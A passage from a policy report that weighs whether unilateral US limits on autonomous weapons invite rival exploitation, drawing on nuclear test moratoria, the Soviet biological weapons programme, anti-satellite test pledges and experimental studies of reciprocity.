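Distrust isn't a dependable safeguard, because people can also trust a machine too much. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Horowitz, described generals over-trusting their dashboards as the greater danger. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't establish that AI selected the school, but a commander could easily make the same kind of mistake with a display that presents a target as certain.

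Accidents can also make a country lose allies and, as Senator Ruben Gallego warned, access to their bases. In a June 2026 letter, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries would try to cause such incidents, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons it kept on or moved through their territory (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

The letter doesn't cite a case in which an autonomous weapon caused the United States to lose a base, so this reply has no more examples to support it than the exploitation argument does. But the danger is plausible, and it affects the United States more than its rivals because American forces depend heavily on foreign bases. The same accident might do much less harm to Russia or China, which gives the United States a better reason to be careful but also means that a rival risks less by being reckless.

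Horowitz expects self-interest to lead the American military to put reliability first whatever the directive requires. If so, the same self-interest should restrain rival armies, and they would skip fewer tests than supporters of the exploitation argument fear. The directive's testing rules would also add little to what a sensible army would do anyway.

### Could the United States catch up?

The directive is easy to suspend in an emergency, which makes it a weak commitment but also harder for a rival to exploit. The Army could build and try out a prototype of its tank-hunting drone now, then seek a waiver of senior review if a rival fielded something similar. Officials have said the country might be compelled to build such weapons in that case.

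A waiver saves only the time that approval would have taken. The United States would still have to build factories, train operators and collect data from combat. American intelligence might also fail to notice a rival's progress until a war had begun, because a software update can make a drone far more capable without changing how it looks. In a war that lasted a few weeks, even an immediate waiver could come too late.

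The United States can prepare for this without giving up its standard. *Defining Autonomy* recommends experimenting now with autonomous systems in American military exercises, which the directive already allows. Exercises won't teach engineers as much as fighting a real enemy would, but they can reveal faults without anyone dying.

### The "green light" criticism

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the directive makes autonomous weapons easier to build. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version seemed meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they could now see which criteria they had to satisfy. Paul Scharre made a similar point about the 2012 version, which required a review but didn't explain how to start one.

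Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, notes that the phrase "provide sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. He infers that designers who methodically meet each requirement can expect approval. The new flow chart and working group make that easier. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz described the group's job as helping to "put the paper package together" for senior officials, who would still make the decision.

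Klare acknowledges that the Pentagon also made the rules stricter in one sense by adding its ethical principles for AI. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise concluded that the update brought clarity rather than substantial change. But clarity can matter a great deal to an engineer who has avoided autonomy for fear of breaking a rule. Horowitz writes that the policy enables the development of autonomous weapons. He and Klare largely agree about what the directive does, but they disagree about whether to welcome it.

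If they are right, the directive exposes the United States to little exploitation and may even speed up work on some weapons. It also gives a rival little evidence of American restraint, since a government that wanted autonomous weapons as soon as possible would have good reason to write a clear approval procedure. Horowitz believes that the directive "sends a strong signal internationally", but his example is other countries using it as a model for their own policies, which they could do without believing that the United States is holding back.

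The evidence that the clearer procedure encourages approvals is also incomplete, since nobody outside the government can tell whether it has led to more of them.

### What secrecy could hide

No public source documents a case in which a rival gained a military advantage from American restraint on autonomous weapons, but that doesn't prove it hasn't happened. The Pentagon has refused to discuss individual reviews, so senior officials could have rejected a weapon, or made the Army redesign one, without the public hearing about it. Russia and China have similar reasons to hide both their successes and the accidents that might show the dangers of rushing.

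The Trump administration blames earlier rules for slowing the military down, but it hasn't published a good example, which would help its case. It may have no striking example, or it may have one that would reveal too much about an American weapon.

Members of Congress are better placed to find out, because they receive the Pentagon's yearly report on its reviews. Even that report would leave out any weapon that an officer never proposed because he wrongly thought the rules forbade it.

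## What happened when states limited other weapons first?

Nobody outside government can say whether the United States has lost an advantage because of Directive 3000.09, but more is known about older weapons. Governments have declassified many of their papers on nuclear tests, and former Soviet scientists have described a secret biological weapons programme. In seven cases, outsiders can follow much of what happened after one state limited a weapon first.

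| First move | Cost to the state that moved first | Could a rival check? | What the rival did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then the United States and Britain, pause nuclear tests, 1958 | Delays to new weapons | Large tests, yes; small underground ones, not reliably | Each side paused, then Moscow resumed | Almost three years |
| United States publicises its nuclear locks, 1962 | Some secrecy | No | Later fitted its own, for unclear reasons | Locks are still in use |
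| United States halts atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little, since it could test underground | Yes, from fallout | Signed a treaty within two months | Still in force |
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Little, since it had nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | The American limit still holds |
| Soviet Union halts all nuclear tests, 1985 | More than a year of lost tests | Mostly | Kept testing | Almost 19 months |
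| United States withdraws most tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | About 3,000 ageing weapons | Only in part | Made similar pledges eight days later | Partly still in force, with doubts about Russia |
| United States gives up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, 2022 | Little | Yes, from debris | Russia and China rejected the pledge but appear not to have tested since | Still in force, as far as is known |

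### The test pause of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked other nuclear powers to do the same, but the United States continued testing. The Soviet Union had finished its largest series of tests days earlier, so it initially gave up little by stopping.

President Dwight Eisenhower had considered a similar gesture for years. In May 1954 he told his advisers that accepting a moratorium on nuclear testing could put the Russians "on the spot", because other countries thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute. Senior Pentagon officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

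In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a monitoring system could detect nuclear tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Both sides rushed to finish their tests. The United States tested in Nevada until 30 October, the day before talks opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) drew public attention to the Soviet tests. His offer allowed him to resume testing in response, but he chose not to, and the pause survived.

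*Time* reported in 1959 that the pause seriously hindered U.S. research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that Eisenhower overruled both the Pentagon and the commission to extend it until the end of the year. That December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said no satisfactory agreement was in sight and blamed Soviet experts for refusing to discuss seriously how well seismic instruments could detect underground explosions.

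The American pledge then expired, but each side still waited for the other to test first, though neither had promised to. American scientists did carry out a few dozen experiments to find out whether an accident could set off their warheads. These released almost no nuclear energy, and the government did not count them as tests. A rival that detected them might have counted them as tests, even though their purpose was to make the weapons safer.

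In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests over three months and puts the largest at 58 megatons. Later Russian records list more than 50 tests that year, and historians usually put the largest at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

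President John F. Kennedy believed that Moscow had secretly prepared to test nuclear weapons while it negotiated, and in March 1962 he promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". His complaint resembles the argument that rivals would exploit unilateral limits on military AI. But the Soviet Union had not broken a treaty, and the American pledge had expired twenty months before Soviet testing resumed. France, an American ally, had also begun testing in February 1960, which gave Moscow at least an excuse to resume.

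### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, fifteen months after that promise, Kennedy offered another moratorium without inspections. In a speech at American University, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that it would "not be the first to resume."

This offer was safer because it covered only tests in the atmosphere, whose radioactive debris drifts across borders, so each side could detect cheating by the other without on-site inspections. It was also safer because the United States stayed ready to resume these tests. Eight days after the speech, officials met to plan further tests and made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests and improvements to a Pacific island test base, according to a State Department document summary. The country gave up little in the short term, because its forces had finished a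 long atmospheric series the previous November and could keep testing underground.

The response looks like a clear case of reciprocity. American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The next day, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American negotiator Averell Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union (later Russia) has tested in the atmosphere since.

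But the process had begun before the pledge. In the same speech, Kennedy (1963) announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a test ban. He presented his pledge as a show of good faith in those talks, and said it was no substitute for a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that ten days after the speech, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on a hotline between their capitals. They had been discussing it since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both.

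The speech may still have helped. Khrushchev had to defend any deal to his colleagues and to Chinese critics, which was easier when an American president spoke of shared interests. Kennedy also took a political risk by giving the speech. One Ohio newspaper called it an "appeasement cue".

Kennedy had wanted the treaty to ban underground tests as well, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Each country then tested hundreds of weapons underground. The treaty spared people a great deal of fallout, and it probably lasted partly because both militaries could still develop weapons by testing underground.

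### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

In 1985 the Soviet Union went first. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was due to end that December, but he extended it four times. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* records that one extension would last only until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April 1986, and the Soviet news agency announced the end of the moratorium the next day, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl accident.

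The United States never joined the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. A White House spokesman said that nuclear weapons remained an important part of American deterrence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. American officials also complained that the Soviet Union had completed a busy round of tests before stopping.

Gorbachev tried to make the halt easier to verify. He wrote to President Ronald Reagan on 5 December 1985 that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Time described this as a break with 25 years of Soviet refusals. In 1986 he also allowed a private group of American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Reagan offered expert talks on verification, but the United States continued testing.

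In August 1986, Gorbachev extended the Soviet Union's halt to nuclear testing. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the United States and western Europe. They also noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to the Soviet public, and suspected that he faced pressure to resume testing.

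By December the pressure to end the halt had become public. A Soviet statement said that the United States had conducted 24 tests since the halt began, four of them unannounced, and that the Soviet Union "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Soviet N-tests to resume*, a news report archived by Papers Past, described signs that the Soviet armed forces no longer thought the halt's political rewards justified its military setbacks.

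Soviet leaders planned their return to nuclear testing carefully. On 8 December 1986, a group of senior officials that included the defence minister proposed announcing that the country would resume testing after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Under their draft resolution, the party's propaganda department would support the decision at home and abroad, and the ministries would have a week to submit test plans (translation from the Wilson Center, 1986). The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

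It is hard to say that the United States exploited the Soviet moratorium, because it already had a test programme and did not need Soviet restraint to continue it. Still, it gained tests while its rival gained none. The moratorium may have helped bring about later talks. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full negotiations on nuclear testing before December, starting with verification, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. But by then relations were improving for other reasons, and the two sides had nearly finished a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

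### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range and meant for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. On 5 October Gorbachev made similar promises. Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, confirmed and somewhat expanded them in January 1992.

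The United States eventually dismantled about 3,000 weapons under these pledges: around 1,300 artillery shells, more than 800 missile warheads and nearly 900 naval depth bombs. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to 21,700 weapons. American officials now estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000, although some of that decline resulted from aging weapons and a lack of money.

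In *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Corin describes the promises as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which are politically but not legally binding and which nobody can verify. Each government acted on its own announcement, without waiting for a treaty.

Bush had unusually good reasons to act. A failed coup in August had shown how weak the Soviet government was, and American officials feared it might lose control of small nuclear weapons scattered across republics that were about to become independent. The weapons he gave up were also becoming less useful, because with Germany reunited, many American shells and short-range missiles in Europe could have hit only Germans or their newly friendly neighbours.

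Bush could also expect a good response. The National Security Archive (2016) concluded from declassified documents that his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. In that sense Bush was replying to Gorbachev, even though his own announcement came first.

Without inspections, the United States and Russia later disagreed about what Russia had done. In 2004 a State Department official said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises, and Moscow replied that goodwill gestures were not obligations. In 2020 the department reported for the first time that Russia was not keeping all its promises, according to The Washington Times (2020), which misnames the initiatives. The promise in question was to eliminate nuclear warheads for ground forces and stop making them.

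The Arms Control Association's later *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, which covers a report from about 2022, says instead that the State Department found Russia in compliance with these pledges. The accounts are hard to reconcile without the intelligence behind them. The list of nuclear agreements in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has nothing between the New START treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where an earlier edition had a chapter on the pledges.

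Both sides have also moved away from the spirit of 1991. Russia announced in 2023 that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines, which would partly reverse the naval withdrawal. Still, thousands of weapons that soldiers once kept close to the front are gone, and rebuilding them would take years, longer than amending a directive.

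### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Journalists, including foreign ones, watched the disposal of the stocks. The armed forces gave up little, because the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and officials doubted that germs were useful in war.

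Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft when they settled the final wording, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress by a historian of that programme.

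At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. It became the largest and most sophisticated such programme any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It occupied 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. Britain and the United States learned the details only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. They pressed Gorbachev about the programme as many as fifteen times. He denied that it existed, but Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

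This is the most alarming precedent for anyone worried about unilateral restraint. One state disarmed, and its rival signed the treaty that followed but then cheated for about twenty years.

The evidence suggests that American restraint failed to stop the Soviet programme but did not cause it. The programme began in 1928, decades before Nixon's decision and at a time when, as Leitenberg notes, no other country had one. His co-author on a history of the programme, Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors behind the expansion:

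- The existing programme gave its supporters an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Influential scientists wanted the country to invest in genetic engineering.
- The armed forces liked to acquire any new Western technology.
- The General Staff thought such weapons might tip the balance against the United States or China.
- The government expected to keep the work secret.

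The list does not include an American withdrawal. The most effective lobbyist, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, seems to have wanted money for a field in which the Soviet Union was falling behind. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may not be authentic.

Nixon's decision may even have helped opponents of the Soviet programme. Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a nuclear power, a view that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, had to overcome. Zilinskas suggests that the American judgement that such weapons were not militarily useful might have strengthened this view.

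Smirnov could do so partly because many people in Moscow did not believe the Americans had stopped. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the American programme had ended, but they may not have told the officials below them.

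American officials also undermined their own signal. The FBI and the US Army were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, including, after November 1969, claims that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year.

According to the Bangor Daily News (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and on party documents from 1986 to 1992 that do not mention the deception. The documents from 1971 remain closed. Both statements can be true if the deception increased production of one agent in a programme that would have grown anyway.

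Exploitation did play a part. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners wanted powerful weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against, and the convention made surprise easier by encouraging other countries to relax. A treaty without inspectors therefore gave Moscow more to exploit than Nixon's announcement had.

The military gain is less obvious. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could deliver biological weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

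### Anti-satellite tests since 2022

Among earlier limits on weapons, the American promise on anti-satellite tests is the most like a unilateral standard for military AI. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites in such a test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including Russians, had to take shelter.

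The promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is clear and easy to check, because the word "destructive" leaves little room for argument and anyone with good radar can see a cloud of debris. It is also narrow, since a state can keep it while building and storing the missiles, firing them at empty points in space, or developing satellites that attack other satellites. When the United States made the promise, it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and had no pressing need to do so again.

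Other governments joined quickly. Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and by late 2023, 37 states had made it, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment.

Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The other 36 states on the list renounced something they had never done, much as some allies did with fully autonomous weapons. Their support may help make anti-satellite missile tests disreputable, but it does not remove any existing threat to American satellites.

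Russia and China prefer a treaty banning weapons in space, which they first proposed in 2008. The United States objects that the treaty would not ban ground-based missiles and has no way to verify what a satellite is for. Each side has therefore proposed a limit that would not restrict the weapons it prefers.

The conduct of the three holdouts, Russia, China and India, has been more encouraging than their votes. None of them carried out another destructive test of this kind in the three years after the pledge, and none appears to have done so since. But these tests were always rare. Each country carried out one between January 2007 and April 2022, or roughly one every five years among the three. At that average rate, the chance of seeing none in the following four and a half years would still be about 40 percent, so the lack of tests is consistent with either an effective norm or no effect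 at all.

Other work on space weapons has continued. China tested missile-defence interceptors in June 2022 and April 2023, using technology that could also help it hit satellites. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit, which could disable satellites across a wide area if it exploded. Russia denied this. That April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the existing ban on nuclear weapons in space, while China abstained. If the American claim is right, Russia has been developing a far more destructive weapon even as it refrained from one kind of dangerous test.

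### Sharing locks instead of giving up weapons

Under most military AI standards, a state still builds the weapon but builds it more carefully. The closest nuclear precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to put these locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer, a thief or an allied army might otherwise have been able to use one.

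That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. The United States had little to lose from a safer Soviet arsenal, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. It did not have to slow down or give up a weapon to make the suggestion, and it would have wanted its own locks even if the Soviet Union had ignored the suggestion.

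Soviet forces later fitted coded locks too, but nobody has shown that the American example was the reason. The Soviet leadership distrusted its own officers and had long kept tight control of warheads, at first by storing them separately from missiles and aircraft. As with China's attitude to autonomous weapons, a government that fears disobedience has its own reason to adopt a device that prevents it.

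The case also shows the limits of sharing. American officials could describe the purpose of a lock to anyone, but details of the circuits might have taught an enemy how to defeat one. The same worry arose after 2001, when the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. It gave other kinds of help but reportedly withheld these locks. Pakistani officials also worried that a foreign device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A government would probably have the same concern if another country offered it safety software for its drones.

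A weapon can have a lock that adds little safety. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the launch code on Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros for years, because commanders did not want anything to delay a launch. The Air Force denies it. Foreign observers could not have found out what the code was then, and they would find it just as hard to learn whether an American drone crew follows its approval procedure today.

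### Why the successes can mislead

These cases are a poor guide to how often restraint succeeds, because leaders chose when to move first and often did so when they expected a favourable reply. Kennedy spoke after Khrushchev had agreed to talks. Bush took up ideas that Gorbachev had already proposed, just after a coup had left the Soviet Union in need of Western help.

A made-up example shows how much leaders' choices about when to move first can distort the record. Suppose leaders have 100 opportunities to limit a weapon first, and their rivals would reciprocate in 30 of them. The leaders are good but imperfect judges, so they act in 25 of those 30 cases and in 15 of the other 70. Historians would find 40 first moves, 25 of them reciprocated, and might report a success rate of 62.5 percent. A leader who relied on that figure and moved first at every opportunity would succeed only 30 percent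 of the time.

The figure could also overstate the effect of the first move, because some of the 25 rivals might have limited their weapons anyway. In late 1991, for example, the Soviet Union could hardly afford to guard its tactical nuclear weapons and might have withdrawn many of them regardless of what Bush said.

Counting insincere offers as failed attempts at reciprocity can also make restraint look less effective than it is. A government may make an offer that it expects its rival to refuse, because the refusal will embarrass the rival. Eisenhower saw this attraction in a test moratorium, and American analysts suspected Gorbachev of the same motive. Governments also tend to stop testing when they have little to lose by it. The Soviet Union stopped just after a series of tests in 1958, and Kennedy had only recently completed a series when he stopped. These cases provide little evidence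 of how a rival would respond to a major sacrifice.

Other cases are missing from the record because states kept them secret. A state that slowed a weapons programme because its rival had done so would have no reason to announce it, and a state that cheated would want to hide it. The Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for years longer if a scientist had not defected from the Soviet biological programme in 1989.

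With so few cases, no single explanation holds up well. Verification seems to help, since both sides could monitor atmospheric tests and neither could monitor germ laboratories. But Gorbachev offered inspectors in 1985 and got no moratorium in return, while the withdrawals of 1991 went ahead without inspectors. Kennedy could act more easily because he gave up little, but Nixon gave up little as well. In every case where the rival reciprocated, it already had its own reasons to accept the limit.

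Gorbachev's two offers to halt nuclear tests are the nearest thing to a fair comparison. He made the first in 1985, and the United States refused it for a year and a half. He made much the same offer in October 1991, when he answered Bush and announced a one-year halt. Congress passed its own moratorium within twelve months, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. By the time the moratorium passed, the Soviet Union no longer existed and many members of Congress saw little need for new warheads.

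## What do experiments and statistical studies show about reciprocity?

Historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why a rival reciprocated. Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can describe the same concession to hundreds of people, change one detail for half of them and compare the answers. Statistical studies of governments can't do this, but they cover far more than seven cases.

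No published study appears to have tested a unilateral military AI standard directly. The evidence comes from studies of other subjects, such as missile games, prisoners of war and the Iran nuclear deal.

### Computer tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In each round, two programs that cooperated earned 3 points each, and two that betrayed each other earned 1 each. If only one betrayed, it earned 5 and the other got nothing.

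The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. It won again when 62 programs entered a second tournament. A match against a program that always betrays illustrates why its condition matters:

| Strategy | Its own points over 200 rounds | The betrayer's points |
|---|---|---|
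| Always cooperate | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tit for Tat | 199 | 204 |

Tit for Tat loses this match narrowly, but the betrayer does badly too. Against another cooperative program, either strategy earns 600.

Cooperating first did little harm. The top eight programs in the first tournament never betrayed first. Forgiving too much was riskier. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two betrayals in a row, would have won the first tournament but finished 24th in the second. One of its opponents there, called Tester, began with a betrayal. If the other program retaliated, Tester backed off. If not, Tester betrayed in every other round, which Tit for Two Tats never punished.

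These programs always had accurate information about their opponents' moves. If one copy of Tit for Tat misreads a single move by another copy, the two can end up taking turns defecting, which lowers their average score from 3 points a round to 2.5. Governments would misread each other's software tests far more than once.

### Games with people

People in laboratories have responded better to generosity than Axelrod's programs did. In a 1968 experiment, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's GRIT plan with a simulated arms race in which players chose how much to cooperate, some of them against opponents the experimenters secretly controlled. According to Basel Peace Office's *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022), conciliatory moves and honest announcements worked better than either tit for tat or leaving pairs of players to themselves. One likely reason is that two nervous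 players who copy each other can stay hostile for a long time, until one takes a chance.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1978 and found that it broadly supported GRIT, though most of the experiments tested only parts of the plan. An experiment published in 1981 compared two ways of announcing cooperation. After ten rounds, players received either a handwritten note from their opponent or no note. One note promised cooperation if the player cooperated too, while the other promised it unconditionally, because that was how both sides would earn the most points. Both notes drew more cooperation than no note. The unconditional note drew more than the conditional one, especially once the sender was cooperating every time and had become easy to exploit.

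That is encouraging for a state that wants to go first, but other experiments found that generosity needs some protection against exploitation. In one, the opponent first responded to the player's penalties and later began promising to cooperate. Players who had met equal retaliation cooperated more at first, but the effect faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when they exploited its promises.

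Morton Deutsch and colleagues compared several strategies in 1967. Players readily exploited an opponent that turned the other cheek. They cooperated most with one that rewarded cooperation and defended itself when attacked, without striking back. This fits the earlier suggestion that a state keep its safety tests unconditional and respond to its rival in other ways.

The players in such games were mostly students with little at stake, and they could see their opponent's move after each round. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, made the game somewhat more realistic. Players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons before choosing, the other side could refuse, and either side could launch a surprise attack. Even in this version, inspectors only had to look at a number, which is much easier to check than software.

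### Three great powers in the Cold War

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocity between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used collections of news reports in which researchers had scored each event between these countries by how friendly or hostile it was. They tested whether one country's behaviour helped to predict another's next move, after accounting for the second country's own earlier behaviour.

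The powers tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, but they also tended to repeat their own past behavior, so a government that was hostile one month was likely to be hostile the next. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that a sustained series of friendly moves was more likely to draw cooperation than a single gesture.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government keeps 80 percent of any change in its attitude from one month to the next, and its attitude also improves by a tenth of the friendliness its rival has just shown. A single gesture worth 10 points improves its attitude by 1 point, which fades to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. If the rival repeats the gesture every month, the improvement grows from 1 point to 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5. By this reasoning, publishing Directive 3000.09 once would achieve little, while visibly keeping to it for years might achieve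 more.

The news reports cover public events, such as summits, threats and troop movements, so they would never include the hours an army spends testing software. The two superpowers also had many reasons to improve relations at the same time, and statistics can only partly separate the effects of those reasons from each side's responses to the other.

### Restraint during war

The laws of war are a harder test of reciprocity because enemies already at war have no court to turn to. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that ratifying a treaty was associated with better behaviour by democracies but not by other governments. Each side responded more strongly to the other's conduct when both had ratified.

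*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) gives a longer account of the data, which cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and an assistant, Hyeran Jo, rated how each side treated each of its enemies in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Of the 947 ratings based on evidence, 41 percent recorded no violations and 6 percent recorded that a state had ignored the rules altogether. Enemies usually behaved alike, with the two sides no more than one level apart on a four-level scale in over 90 percent of cases.

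Such a match could arise without reciprocity, since a brutal war may lead both sides to act brutally. After allowing for the intensity of the war and other differences, Morrow found that states did respond to each other. The responses were 28 to 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. They were weakest when a state had ratified and its enemy had not.

That last result describes how the bound state behaved, not whether its enemy followed its example, so it doesn't settle whether unilateral standards work. A state bound alone adjusted its conduct least to what its enemy did, which could mean that it kept its word under provocation or that it did little to punish violations. The comparison does suggest that a promise made by both sides supports reciprocity better than a promise made by one. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book that grew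 out of this work, gives two reasons. Treaties make clear what each country expects of the others, and ratification is evidence of whether a country is likely to comply. Countries may also ratify mainly the treaties they already intend to keep, in which case ratification is more a sign of good behaviour than a cause of it.

The kind of rule mattered at least as much as reciprocity. Governments kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. Morrow attributes this to who is able to break each rule. A soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. When individuals break a rule against orders, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government is trying to comply, and retaliation may spiral.

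Military AI standards contain rules of both kinds. A defence ministry decides whether to test a drone before sending it to the front, much as it decides whether to issue gas. Using "appropriate" judgment before launching the drone is up to thousands of individual officers, so that part of the standard is likely to produce more violations and misunderstandings. Violations of a testing rule are harder to detect than violations of a gas ban, though, because soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas but not when it has skipped a software trial.

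Each rating in the data covers a whole war, so it can't show who reacted to whom. If both sides behaved well, they may have feared retaliation, or they may have held back regardless of what the other side did. Armies also hide atrocities, and where evidence about one side was missing, the researchers often had to assume a typical level of violations.

The prospect of reciprocity may also affect voters. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to comply too.

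### How people read a friendly gesture

A concession reassures a rival only if people on the other side see it as a concession. In April and May 2021, researchers asked 4,575 American adults to imagine that Russia had closed some of its Arctic military bases in 2027, before the United States had made any concession. Some read that Russia had closed one base, and others that it had closed all but two. The researchers also varied which country was initially stronger in the Arctic. Respondents then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

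| Stronger in the Arctic at the start | Support for closing US bases after a small gesture | Support after a large gesture |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 45% |
| Russia | 18% | 44% |

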